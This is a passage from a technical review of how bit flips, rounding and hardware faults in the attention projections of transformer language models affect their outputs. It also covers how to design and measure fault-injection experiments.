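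Budzinskiy and colleagues derived a worst-case bound on the error that grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also simulated 5,000 random draws of a transformer with 40 identical layers, random parameters and vectors of 20 numbers. The mean error grew almost exponentially with depth, but the median was orders of magnitude lower. A few draws with very large errors therefore dominate the mean, and most draws have far smaller errors than the bound suggests. The theory assumes one attention head per layer and the same precision for every operation, whereas real models have many heads and often use higher precision for sensitive steps.

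Haris and colleagues instead disturb all inputs at once and average the product of the disturbed and undisturbed outputs. In an approximate calculation for a stack of feed-forward layers with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, this average falls towards 0.21. Even two identical inputs give 0.5 instead of 1 after one layer, so the fall does not measure error alone. Their theory also leaves out residual connections, normalisation and the causal mask, so we can learn little from it about how a fault would travel through a complete model.

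Extremely small disturbances behave differently again. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by tiny amounts. They found three regimes:

- The smallest changes vanish in rounding and leave the output exactly the same.
- Somewhat larger ones set off rounding differences that grow quickly in the early layers, almost regardless of the direction of the change. A change of $10^{-10}$ behaved this way in Llama.
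- Changes large enough to outweigh the rounding noise, such as 0.1 in Llama, have effects that depend on their direction, as the derivatives predict.

Islam and colleagues report that disturbances can grow by a factor of more than a million. This factor is the size of a sudden jump in the output divided by the size of a minute change in the input, so the jump itself can be small. The largest drift they list for the model's final hidden vector is 0.015. A fault whose effect is smaller than ordinary rounding noise is therefore unlikely to do more harm than that noise.

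Islam and colleagues call the middle regime chaotic, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) also reports signs of deterministic chaos in language models. Farid cautions that a forward pass has only 6 to about 100 layers, but the standard definitions of chaos concern long-run behaviour.

None of these growth factors can predict the effect of an exponent flip, because they depend on derivatives at the correct vector, which do not describe the model's behaviour once one entry is wrong by 1,311. Normalisation then limits the size of the wrong entry but removes most of the useful signal.

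### Infinity and NaN

An infinite value or a NaN can ruin every later prediction within a layer or two. In *ATTNChecker* (2025, first released in 2024), Liang, Li and colleagues traced how this happens during training. They placed one infinite, NaN or nearly infinite value in the result of a matrix multiplication in four older language models (BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa) and examined the steps that followed.

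| One infinite number in | Attention scores | Attention weights | Heads' output | After $W_O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A query | One token's scores infinite | NaN for that token | NaN for that token | NaN for that token |
| A key | One infinite score for each query | NaN for many tokens | NaN for many tokens | NaN for many tokens |
| A value | Correct | Correct | One coordinate wrong in many tokens | Many coordinates wrong in many tokens |

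An attention score of positive infinity becomes NaN in the softmax. To avoid overflow, software normally subtracts the largest score from every score before exponentiating, and infinity minus infinity is NaN. Dividing by the sum then makes all of that query's attention weights NaN. A score of minus infinity is harmless by comparison, because it gives the key a weight of zero, as the causal mask does.

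An infinite entry in a value vector leaves the attention weights correct, but it makes one coordinate of the head's output infinite or NaN for every token that attends to it. $W_O$ then mixes this coordinate into the whole residual vector.

Any sum or product that includes a NaN is NaN. If one token's residual vector is NaN, its key and value in the next layer are too, and every later token computes a score with that key. A NaN that starts in a single query therefore spreads to every later token in the next layer.

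Liang and colleagues also counted how often a fault made the training loss NaN, which stops the model from learning. An infinite number in a query did this in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and an infinite number in a value always did. With nearly infinite numbers, the rates were 10% to 54% for queries, 14% to 50% for keys and 1% to 6% for values.

Faults in values may still be severe despite their low rate, because the count treats a model as trainable if its loss is finite, however bad its predictions are. A nearly infinite query can overflow when the model multiplies it by a key, and the softmax then produces NaN. A nearly infinite value is more likely to stay finite, because the head multiplies it by an attention weight of at most 1 and the next normalisation scales it down.

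A NaN among the scores stopped training every time in BERT and RoBERTa, but in only 55% of cases in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The causal mask probably explains the difference, because it overwrites almost half of the scores in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

Later studies, including *ReaLM* and work by Huang and colleagues, turned to larger, already trained models, where most bit flips produce wrong but finite numbers. Finite errors were also far more common than infinity or NaN in the defective hardware that Tung and colleagues simulated.

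### When an error changes the next token

The model uses the last normalised vector to compute an output score for each token in the vocabulary. If the software always picks the token with the highest score, an error changes the choice only when it makes another token's score the highest. In the prompts that Islam and colleagues tested, the average gap between the top two scores was between 0.54 and 0.98, which tiny disturbances rarely close.

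One experiment shifted the embeddings of the prompt "The capital of France is" until two candidate tokens had almost equal scores, then tested a grid of further changes in steps of $10^{-10}$. About 16% of neighbouring grid points gave different tokens, with no smooth boundary between the two choices. Rounding alone, or a fault, can therefore decide the next token when two candidates are nearly tied.

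A very large error can override any lead. If one entry of the last residual vector is wrong by 1,311, as in the normalisation example, normalisation shrinks a correct lead of 10 to about 0.5. The wrong entry is still about 64 after normalisation, and it multiplies one column of the final matrix. The scores then depend mostly on that column, which is the same for every text.

### What stays wrong as the text grows

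Wrong keys and values can stay in the cache even if the next token is correct. If the fault changes a token, the wrong token also becomes part of the input. Reloading the parameters and rebuilding the cache from the text then doesn't remove the error, because the text contains the wrong token. A wrong digit early in a calculation can make all the later steps wrong, while a synonym may make no difference.

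A lasting fault can change a token at any generation step. If it changes each token with a probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one change in 500 tokens is 39%. A fault in a single computation can change a token directly only once, but the altered entries it leaves in the cache may still change a later token when the top candidates have close scores.

A changed token could also push a model into repeating itself. Farid studied repetition loops in GPT-2 without hardware faults and tried three ways of adjusting the randomness of sampling to escape them. All three removed exact repetitions, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed setting. He attributes this to the repeated words, which stay in the context and keep leading the model to return to them. A loop that began with a fault could therefore continue after the fault is gone.

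Xie and colleagues compared errors in prefill with errors in decoding, using Llama 2 7B on summarisation and arithmetic. Errors in prefill consistently did more damage. They attribute this to the cache, which is built mostly from the prompt and so stays largely correct if errors begin only in decoding.

### Single bit flips in three models

Huang and colleagues studied in more detail how errors travel during inference. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-LLM 7B and Gemma 7B, models from 2023 and 2024 with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. The 13 tasks covered multiple-choice reasoning, languages other than English, mathematics and programming.

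Each trial flipped a single bit at a random place in the model to cause one memory or computation fault. The researchers repeated this ten times for every test question. The models used float16 and always chose the highest-scoring token, so any change in the output came from the fault. The flips could hit any part of a layer, including the feed-forward part, so the averages do not isolate query, key and value faults.

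Besides prefill and decoding, their software has a first-token stage, which processes only the last prompt token and produces the first token of the answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on four of the tasks, in percent.

| Task | No fault | Fault type | Prefill | First token | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 76.31 | Computation | 75.73 | 73.41 | 76.22 |
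| | | Memory | 74.93 | 75.82 | 76.31 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.71 | Computation | 82.81 | 79.47 | 83.71 |
| | | Memory | 82.05 | 83.12 | 83.71 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 61.22 | Computation | 60.39 | 59.97 | 60.47 |
| | | Memory | 59.29 | 59.02 | 60.23 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43 | Computation | 40.18 | 38.48 | 41.99 |
| | | Memory | 38.23 | 37.43 | 41.85 |

Huang and colleagues report losses of up to 4.25 percentage points in multiple-choice reasoning and 5.01 in tasks that require longer answers. These figures match the averages across models for BoolQ and HumanEval. Individual models lost up to 4.65 points on BoolQ (Phi) and 5.31 on HumanEval (Gemma).

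In multiple-choice tasks, the first token determines the answer, so faults in decoding have almost no effect. Computation faults do the most harm at the first-token stage, where they directly affect the choice of answer. Memory faults do more harm in prefill, where the wrong parameter affects the whole prompt. In all four tasks with longer answers, memory faults reduced average accuracy more than computation faults at every stage, as expected, since a memory fault persists while the model generates the answer.

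The two multilingual tasks showed little difference between fault types. The models did poorly on them even without faults, so they had less accuracy to lose. Faults also sometimes made DeepSeek switch from English to Chinese in the middle of its output.

When a computation fault occurred at the first-token stage, accuracy was about the same whichever early or middle layer it hit, and lower if it hit one of the last three or four. On ARC, Phi scored 85.20 without faults, 81.26 to 82.21 with a fault in any of the first 29 layers, and 80.16 to 80.39 with one in the last three. Huang and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers partly correct errors, and that too few layers follow the last ones for this to work. Within a layer, the final projection of the feed-forward part was the most vulnerable.

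Xie and colleagues found the opposite in *ReaLM*, where earlier layers were more vulnerable. The results probably differ because the faults occurred at different stages. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the cache already held correct keys and values for the rest of the prompt, so layers after the fault could still read them. Xie and colleagues introduced errors during prefill and in every component of a layer, so an error in an early layer could corrupt the keys and values of many tokens in every later layer.

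**Decoding steps.** Huang and colleagues also placed faults at fixed steps between 2 and 64 while Phi solved arithmetic and programming problems. Phi recovered less often from errors at early steps. In one arithmetic problem, they tested every fourth step from 4 to 64 with 100 faults each. Accuracy stayed around 100% for faults at most steps but fell by up to 10% for faults at two of them. They suggest that such steps produce tokens that the rest of the solution depends on, such as a number in the calculation.

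Flipping a bit directly in the KV cache reduced accuracy on ARC by 0.23 points for DeepSeek and 0.78 for Phi, less than a flip in a parameter did. Phi scored 84.16 with faults in keys and 84.28 with faults in values. Large faults have a greater effect in values than in keys, but these scores were close because most of the random flips were small and each affected only one token's entry.

The cache results varied sharply between neighbouring layers. Phi scored 82.50 with faults in layer 8 and 73.33 with faults in layer 9. Since the averages for keys and values are both above 84, layers as sensitive as layer 9 must be rare. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because the score for one layer comes from fewer trials than the average over all layers.

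Flipping the top exponent bit did by far the most damage. When computation faults in prefill flipped that bit, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell to 62.79, where random guessing would score 50. Flipping any other bit left accuracy at 80.46 or higher. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, and a sixteenth of its 21-point loss is 1.3 points, almost exactly the 1.29-point average loss from random flips in the main experiment. Averages over random bits therefore mostly reflect a few severe failures among many harmless flips.

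Models recovered less well from errors in bfloat16 than in any other format tested. Huang and colleagues attribute this to bfloat16's large exponent field. Float32 has the same number of exponent bits, so its worst flip is just as large, but a random flip in a float32 number has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the worst bit, compared with 1 in 16 in bfloat16. This advantage disappears if every stored bit is equally likely to flip, because a float32 model has twice as many bits.

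Phi averaged 65.54 over all 13 tasks without a fault. One flip during prefill lowered the average by about 1.6 points, to 63.97, and two flips in the same parameter lowered it by about 3.6 points, to 61.92. The drop is larger mostly because two flips are about twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit.

The researchers also tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 41.9 billion parameters. It divides the feed-forward part into separate networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. A memory fault in prefill lowered its ARC score by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary Phi model. Only 20% to 30% of the experts were active, so many faults hit parameters that the model didn't use. The query, key and value projections don't get this protection, because the model uses them for every token.

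## How to test the effect of a fault

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, a random bit flip lowered average accuracy by at most about five percentage points. The choice of software can change accuracy by more than that. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five inference engines (the programs that run trained models) with a reference implementation. They kept the parameters, prompts, number format and GPU the same, yet one small reasoning model's scores on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K varied between 61.87% and 78.47%. A fault test therefore has to compare each faulty run with a fault-free run on exactly the same set-up.

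### The steps of a test

The first step is to hold constant the model file, the number format, the inference engine and its version, the GPU, the prompts and the number of texts the engine handles at once. The test should also use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, so that random sampling cannot change the answer. Even then, two runs may differ. Pape and colleagues ran Qwen3 Thinking 30B on a science benchmark with 12 random seeds and greedy decoding. The reference implementation, Hugging Face Transformers, gave the same score every time, but scores from the vLLM engine had a spread of ±2.56 points.

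Pape and colleagues attribute such differences partly to speed optimisations. One of these, prefix caching, stores the keys and values of a prompt's opening so that later requests can reuse them. This can invalidate a fault test, because the engine may reuse correct keys after the experimenter has corrupted $W_K$, or faulty keys after the experimenter has repaired it. Turning prefix caching off or emptying the cache between trials prevents this.

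The next step is to run the whole test without a fault at least twice and save the outputs. The difference between these runs is the noise that any fault effect has to exceed. Scoring can add noise too. When Huang and colleagues injected faults after the model had chosen its answer, Phi's score on one multiple-choice task still moved by about 0.1 points, which they attribute to the step that extracts the answer from the text. Saving internal values as well makes it possible to trace an error but takes space. For one text of 1,000 tokens, the attention weights of Llama 3.1 8B come to about 512 million numbers, or 1 GB at two bytes each.

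The experimenter should choose the fault before looking at any results, and record the layer, matrix, row, column, bit, original value and random seed. The right matrix is harder to find in some models. Phi stores the query, key and value projections as a single block called `qkv_proj`, whereas Gemma and DeepSeek keep them separate. After a random flip in the combined block, the experimenter can't tell which projection changed without noting which row the flip hit.

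Reading the parameter back after injecting the fault confirms that it changed. Chai and colleagues make a similar check after each run, comparing the number of faults their software injected with the number they planned. The next step is to repeat the fault-free test with the fault in place. It is important to decide beforehand how to count runs that crash or return NaN, because leaving them out would remove the worst failures from the results.

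Flipping the same bit again or copying back the saved value undoes a bit flip. Subtracting the error does not work. In float16, adding 1,311 to a parameter of 0.02 gives 1,311, because numbers of that size are 1 apart, and subtracting 1,311 then leaves 0. Howard's GoldenTransformer tool copies the original parameters where necessary and can roll a fault back. A tester can then check the restoration by comparing a checksum of the whole matrix with one from before the fault, emptying the KV cache and rerunning a prompt whose fault-free output was saved. On a deterministic set-up, the new output should match the saved one exactly.

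### Parameters, activations or GPU instructions

The simplest way to study a memory fault is to change the stored parameter. Huang and colleagues do this with LLMFI, a tool that attaches small functions, called hooks, to chosen parts of a model. A hook can flip a bit in a parameter just before a matrix multiplication, or in the resulting activation just after it. Their runs took about 10% to 15% longer than fault-free ones, so the method is fast enough for whole benchmarks.

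Both kinds of injection leave out much of what happens on a GPU. A hook does not capture the masking effect of later additions, and it cannot reproduce a fault in a memory address. NVBitFI, a tool that flips bits in the registers used by GPU instructions, covers both cases. Chai and colleagues extended it for language models. A first run lists the instructions the model executes. The software then picks an instruction, a register and a bit, and flips that bit when a second run reaches the instruction.

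Each run ended in a masked fault, silent corruption (any change in the output tokens) or a detected error, which usually crashes the program. Averaged over six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters, a single bit flip caused silent corruption or a detected error in 21.7% of runs. Flips in low-order bits hardly ever caused silent corruption, but about 17% of them caused a detected error, mainly because registers also hold addresses. Of 200 silent corruptions examined, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses, including one case where the GPU wrote a correct number to the wrong place.

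This realism takes so much computation that Chai and colleagues tested only one question or passage from each dataset. Summarising one passage took trillions of instructions. Their results therefore show how the outcome varies between faults, but very little about how it varies between texts. A random instruction also isn't labelled as belonging to $W_Q$ or $W_V$, so they found the affected component by comparing each layer's activations with the fault-free values. When attention's output was visibly wrong, the model's final output was wrong in roughly 3% to 6% of cases. This figure is not comparable with the 21.7%, because it leaves out faults that never changed attention's output.

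| Injection point | Example tools | Suitable for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | LLMFI, GoldenTransformer | Memory faults | Crashes and wrong addresses |
| Activations | LLMFI, PyTorchFI | Computation faults | Masking during the calculation, crashes and wrong addresses |
| GPU instructions | NVBitFI | Brief computation faults and crashes | Parameters that stay wrong; variation over a full benchmark |
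| Simulated circuits | GPGPU-Sim | Faults in a particular circuit | Recent GPUs, whose designs are secret; large models |

Specialised simulators can reduce the trade-off between speed and realism. *DLAFI* describes one for permanent faults in systolic arrays, the grids of arithmetic units at the core of many AI accelerators. The simulator is about a thousand times faster than simulating the hardware and can handle language models. To study one wrong number in $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$, though, parameter injection is the right choice because it reproduces the fault directly.

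### What to measure

A fault can change attention a great deal without changing the answer, so it helps to measure at several points. The faulty and fault-free models should get the same tokens, except in studies of generated text. Otherwise, once the models generate different tokens, their later inputs differ too.

**Attention scores.** Adding the same number to all of a query's scores has no effect, so subtract the mean change before measuring its size:

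$$E_s(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{u \le t}\big(\Delta s_{t,u} - \overline{\Delta s}_t\big)^2}$$

**Attention weights.** The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in a token's attention weights, $\tfrac12\sum_u |a'_{t,u} - a_{t,u}|$. It gives the share of attention that has moved and cannot exceed 1. In the worked example, raising an entry of $W_Q$ to 8 moved 25% of token 3's attention, as did raising it to 1,311.

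Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which is $\sum_u a_{t,u}\ln(a_{t,u}/a'_{t,u})$. It is 1.12 for the smaller fault and, in exact arithmetic, about 230 for the larger one. Ordinary software rounds token 2's weight to zero under the larger fault, which makes the divergence infinite. The head's output is nearly the same under both faults, so the KL divergence greatly exaggerates the difference between them.

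A fault in $W_V$ doesn't change the attention scores or attention weights in its own layer, so neither can be used to compare it with a fault in $W_Q$ or $W_K$. The three kinds of fault can first be compared fairly at the head's output or in the residual stream. A common measure is the relative error $\lVert r'_t - r_t\rVert / \lVert r_t\rVert$, where $r_t$ and $r'_t$ are the residual stream at position $t$ without and with the fault. This error can be tracked from layer to layer, but it treats all directions alike, although later layers may depend heavily on one direction and ignore another.

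The KL divergence works well for comparing next-token probabilities, because it weights each possible token by its probability without the fault. In the earlier example with the red and blue keys, the fault in $W_K$ cut the probability of "red" from 91% to 11%, a divergence of about 1.7. The fault in $W_V$ gave a divergence of about 0.0001. A simpler measure is the typical change in the log-probability of the top token. Pape and colleagues found that most engines differed from the reference by less than 0.01 on this measure, or about 1% in probability. A fault with a smaller effect than that alters the probabilities no more than switching software does.

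Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. The fault in $W_K$ raises the loss from 0.09 to 2.24 if the text continues with "red", but lowers it from 2.40 to 0.11 if the text continues with "blue". Over a long text, such increases and decreases partly cancel, so perplexity can stay almost constant while many predictions change.

**Task accuracy.** Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in accuracy. If a fault turns 30 right answers in 1,000 wrong and 20 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although at least 50 answers have changed. A test should therefore count the changes in both directions and report how often the faulty model disagrees with the fault-free one. In the comparison by Pape and colleagues, the engine with the 16.6-point loss disagreed with the reference on 27.37% of the answers.

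**Behaviour.** Some damage doesn't show up in accuracy. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found that a model could appear resistant to random bit flips when judged by accuracy, even though the quality of its generated text fell significantly. Tests of behaviour can measure repetition, length, unexpected changes of language and the position of the first changed token. They can also count how often the model refuses harmful requests. Those counts need a careful baseline, because the choice of engine alone changed one model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 points in tests by Pape and colleagues.

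### Comparing the three projections fairly

Which projection seems most sensitive can depend on what the experimenter holds equal. In each layer of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, $W_K$ and $W_V$ have 4,194,304 parameters each, and $W_Q$ has four times as many. Changing every parameter by the same amount therefore changes four times as many numbers in $W_Q$ as in $W_K$ or $W_V$.

Suppose that small random errors raise the loss in proportion to the product of the number of wrong parameters, the square of the error and a sensitivity per parameter. Let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ have sensitivities of 2, 6 and 7 and typical parameter magnitudes of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. These six numbers are made up, but the matrix sizes are real. An equal absolute change adds an error of 0.001 to each affected parameter, and an equal relative change adds an error of 10% of the matrix's typical parameter magnitude. The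 table gives the increase in loss in arbitrary units.

| What is equal | $W_Q$ | $W_K$ | $W_V$ | Most sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change, 4,194,304 parameters in each | 2 | 6 | 7 | $W_V$ |
| Absolute change, all parameters | 8 | 6 | 7 | $W_Q$ |
| Relative change, 4,194,304 parameters in each | 8 | 54 | 7 | $W_K$ |
| Relative change, all parameters | 32 | 54 | 7 | $W_K$ |

Each projection ranks first in at least one test, and $W_Q$ moves from last to first when the experimenter corrupts the whole matrix instead of a quarter of it.

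Adding errors of the same absolute size to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ is a poor way to compare faults in queries and keys. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves every attention score the same, but it halves the effect of a fixed error in $W_Q$ and doubles the effect of one in $W_K$. The test could therefore rank the two matrices differently in two models that behave identically. Relative changes avoid this problem because the error scales with the matrix.

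For bit flips, the usual choices are to give each matrix the same number of flips or the same bit-error rate, which is the probability that any given bit flips. At 16 bits per parameter and a rate of $10^{-7}$, one layer of Llama 3 8B gets an average of 27 flips in $W_Q$ and 7 each in $W_K$ and $W_V$. The chance that at least one flip hits a top exponent bit is 81% for $W_Q$ and 34% for $W_K$ or $W_V$. Even if such a flip did the same harm in all three matrices, $W_Q$ would fail more than twice as often.

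An equal bit-error rate is the right choice for predicting how often memory errors will damage a deployed model, because a larger matrix receives more errors. An engineer who can protect only a limited number of parameters needs to know the damage per parameter, and can compare it by flipping the same number of bits in each matrix. Relative changes are more useful for finding which matrix tolerates coarser rounding.

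The same issue affects comparisons between models. *Rotated Robustness* reports 1,000 trials on each of four models, with 8-bit parameters and a bit-error rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Each trial flipped an average of 858,718 bits in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 15.7 million in Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity rose above 100 in 2 trials with the small model and 34 with the large one. The large model failed 17 times as often but also had 18 times as many flips, so the result does not show that its parameters are more fragile. The ratio of failures is also imprecise because the small model failed only twice. The number of flips does not fully explain the difference either, because Llama 2 7B had almost as many as Qwen2.5-7B and failed only once.

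The faults also need to be in the same layers, bit positions and columns of each matrix. Matching columns matters because all three matrices multiply the same input features, and a few features are far larger than the rest. Sharing key and value heads contributes to the real importance of $W_K$ and $W_V$ in Llama 3 8B. To separate the role of keys from the effect of sharing, an experimenter can repeat the test on a model without it, such as Llama 2 7B.

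### Rare collapses

An average can hide occasional faults that destroy the model. *Rotated Robustness* describes 100 random trials on OPT-125M, again with 8-bit parameters and a bit-error rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The model's linear layers hold about 85 million parameters, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. This is a stress test, with far more flips than ordinary memory errors would cause. Most trials did little harm, but about 5% ended in a sudden collapse. In one of these, perplexity rose from about 30 to 1,808.

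Suppose that five of 100 trials had a perplexity of 1,000 and the other 95 had 30. The mean would be about 79, which is not close to the result of any trial. The median would be 30, which gives no sign of the five failures. Averaging the losses and then converting to perplexity would give 36. A useful report therefore includes the share of failures and the worst result as well as the median.

A rate of 5% in 100 trials means five failures. Another 100 random trials would probably give a different number, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain the rate is. The Wilson interval suits small proportions. With $\hat p = 0.05$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

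$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} = 0.0666 \pm 0.0451,$$

or about 2.2% to 11.2%. More trials would narrow it. If a test of 500 trials had 26 failures, which is nearly the same rate, the interval would be about 3.6% to 7.5%. The interval covers only the luck of which bits flipped. It does not cover other models, texts or error rates, or a different definition of failure. The definition matters, because the threshold of 100 in the 1,000-trial tests is about four times the perplexity of the intact OPT-125M, but 19 times that of Llama 2 7B. A Llama model could therefore deteriorate badly without counting as a failure.

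Detecting rarer failures takes more trials. At a true rate of 5%, 59 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but at 0.1% it takes about 3,000. Llama 2 7B failed once in 1,000 trials, which is compatible with any rate from 0.02% to 0.56%. Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate could be almost 0.4%.

The number of independent faults matters as well as the number of questions. Howard tested 30 random faults per layer on the same 50 film reviews, which tests the effect of fault placement but not the effect of the choice of reviews. In his GPT-2 experiment, one of the ten layers had a 95% interval that excluded the fault-free result. Even if none of the faults had any effect, ten independent layers would have a 40% chance of producing at least one such interval.

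How the experimenter assigns faults to questions also affects what the results can show. Huang and colleagues drew new faults for each question, so a severe fault spoiled only one answer and barely changed the average. If they had kept each fault in place for a whole benchmark, a severe one would have produced a very low score. Both designs estimate the same average accuracy, but only the second shows how often a fault ruins the model.

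**Replaying single flips.** When a model collapses after 200,000 flips, the cause could be their combined effect or just one of them. *Rotated Robustness* used a binary search to find out which. In such a search, the experimenter restores the model, replays half of the flips from a failed trial, keeps a half that still causes the collapse, and repeats. About 18 rounds reduce 200,000 flips to one. As a final check, the experimenter replays that flip alone in an otherwise intact model. The search can fail if the collapse needs two flips that end up in different halves.

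They verified three one-bit failures in this way, one in each of three models with 8-bit parameters.

| Model | Perplexity when intact | Perplexity after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.18 | 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 |

The scan gives a rough estimate of how rare such bits are. If every collapse in OPT-125M came from a single critical bit, and other flips never prevented one, a 5% failure rate would imply about 170 critical bits among 680 million. A test that flipped one random bit per trial would then need about 12 million trials for a 95% chance of hitting a critical bit. A few thousand harmless single flips therefore do not show that a model has no one-bit failures. Severe errors appear in far fewer trials with float16 models, because one random flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit.

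Random trials are also a poor way to measure the effect of attacks. Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) showed in *AttentionBreaker* that deliberately chosen flips do far more damage than the same number of random ones.

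## Which projection is most sensitive

Which projection is most sensitive depends on the kind of fault. Rounding a whole matrix usually raises perplexity most when that matrix is $W_V$. Large errors in single results do the most harm in the output projection and the last feed-forward matrix. In a compressed KV cache, keys often need more precision than values. These rankings come from experiments that differ in error size, number format, model and measure of damage.

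### Rounding one projection at a time

Dewage and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took nine open models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and rounded one matrix at a time, the query, key, value or output matrix of a single layer, to 3 or 4 bits. They kept the rest of the model in full precision and measured perplexity on 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2, which gave 2,144 measurements. They then repeated the test on seven of the models with GPTQ, a rounding method that compensates for earlier errors by adjusting the parameters it has not yet rounded, bringing the total to 3,808.

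In the simpler method, each group of 128 neighbouring parameters shares a scale set by the group's largest parameter. The error therefore grows with the size of the matrix's parameters, so the test changes every matrix by nearly the same relative amount. For normally distributed parameters, 3-bit rounding produces an error about a quarter of the typical parameter size.

The table gives each projection's percentage share of the total perplexity increase under simple 3-bit rounding. The last column shows which projection has the largest share under GPTQ.

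| Model | $W_Q$ | $W_K$ | $W_V$ | $W_O$ | Largest with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 14 | 19 | 48 | 19 | $W_V$ (33) |
| Llama 7B | 12 | 12 | 51 | 25 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | 12 | 50 | 25 | $W_O$ (39) |
| Llama 3 8B | 14 | 8 | 42 | 36 | $W_V$ (43) |
| Mistral 7B | 13 | 16 | 41 | 29 | $W_V$ (46) |
| OPT-1.3B | 12 | 39 | 34 | 14 | $W_K$ (38) |
| OPT-6.7B | 28 | 16 | 44 | 12 | $W_V$ (32) |
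| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 15 | 32 | 42 | $W_V$ (36) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 13 | 38 | 37 | Not tested |

Value projections have the largest share in seven of the nine models, at 38% to 51%. The largest share belongs to key projections in OPT-1.3B and output projections in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and to query projections in none of the models. Using GPTQ changes which projection has the largest share in only two of seven models, so the pattern does not depend entirely on the rounding method.

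The shares leave out cases where rounding lowered perplexity, so a projection whose results scatter around zero still gets a share. This probably makes the differences between projections look smaller than they are. The shares also don't show the size of the total increase, and a few layers can account for most of a share.

This last problem seems to affect OPT-6.7B. Its value projections account for 44% of the damage, but projection type explains only 1.3% of the variance between its measurements, less than the 2.4% or so that four arbitrary groups of the same size would explain by chance. $W_V$ therefore probably leads in this model because of a handful of layers.

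Across the nine models, the type of projection explains 18% of the variance on average, well above chance. Dewage and colleagues found that the layer explains 24.5% on average and is the stronger predictor in seven models. However, a model with 32 layers has only four measurements per layer at 3 bits, and 32 arbitrary groups of four would explain about 24% of the variance. Most of the layer's apparent effect could therefore be chance.

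The relative size of the rounding error predicts very little of the damage. Across the layers of one model, for one type of projection, it explained a median of 4.4% of the variance in damage. With 32 layers, an unrelated variable would explain about 3% on average. In Llama 2 7B, the relative error of the value matrices hardly varied between layers (its standard deviation was 0.9% of the mean), yet the damage varied substantially.

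### Damage per parameter

Each share covers a whole matrix, and in models with grouped-query attention the matrices differ in size. In Llama 3 8B, $W_Q$ and $W_O$ each have four times as many parameters as $W_K$ or $W_V$. Dividing each share by the number of parameters in its matrix gives the damage per parameter.

| Matrix | Share of damage (%) | Relative size | Damage per parameter, relative to $W_Q$ |
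|---|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| $W_K$ | 8 | 1 | 2.3 |
| $W_V$ | 42 | 1 | 12 |
| $W_O$ | 36 | 4 | 2.6 |

A fault in an average $W_V$ parameter does 12 times as much damage as one in an average $W_Q$ parameter. Faults in $W_K$ account for the smallest share of the total damage, but they do more damage per parameter than faults in $W_Q$.

The same correction for matrix size removes one of the two exceptions to values ranking first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, $W_O$ has a share of 42% and $W_V$ has 32%, but $W_O$ is six times as large, so an average value parameter does about 4.6 times as much damage as an average output parameter. OPT-1.3B remains an exception because its four matrices are the same size.

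The sharing of value heads among query heads seems to explain much of the gap in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 2 7B, each value head serves one query head, and faults in $W_V$ do 3.8 times as much damage as faults in $W_Q$. In Llama 3 8B, the ratio for the whole matrices is still 3.0, although $W_V$ has only a quarter as many parameters as $W_Q$. This is roughly what we would expect if each wrong value parameter disturbs four heads instead of one. The two models also differ in their training and other dimensions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing.

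Dewage and colleagues suggest two reasons why values are sensitive. One is that value errors reach the head's output without passing through the softmax. In the earlier example of a head splitting its attention between two tokens, a small value fault moved the output almost three times as far as a query fault of the same size. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the value fault raises it about eight times as much. The ratio of 3.8 in Llama 2 7B is of the same order, although the example used invented numbers.

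Their other reason is that value parameters tend to have an unusually narrow distribution, which makes the relative error almost the same in every layer. This helps explain why the relative error cannot predict which value matrices are most sensitive, but not why value matrices are more sensitive than the others.

Giving $W_V$ one extra bit per weight is a precaution against rounding that takes little extra memory. Dewage and colleagues calculate that it raises the average precision of the attention matrices from 3 to 3.25 bits, assuming the four matrices are the same size. In Llama 3 8B, $W_V$ holds only a tenth of the attention parameters, so the average rises to 3.1 bits. Dewage and colleagues did not test how much the extra bit would lower perplexity.

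### Estimates that put keys first

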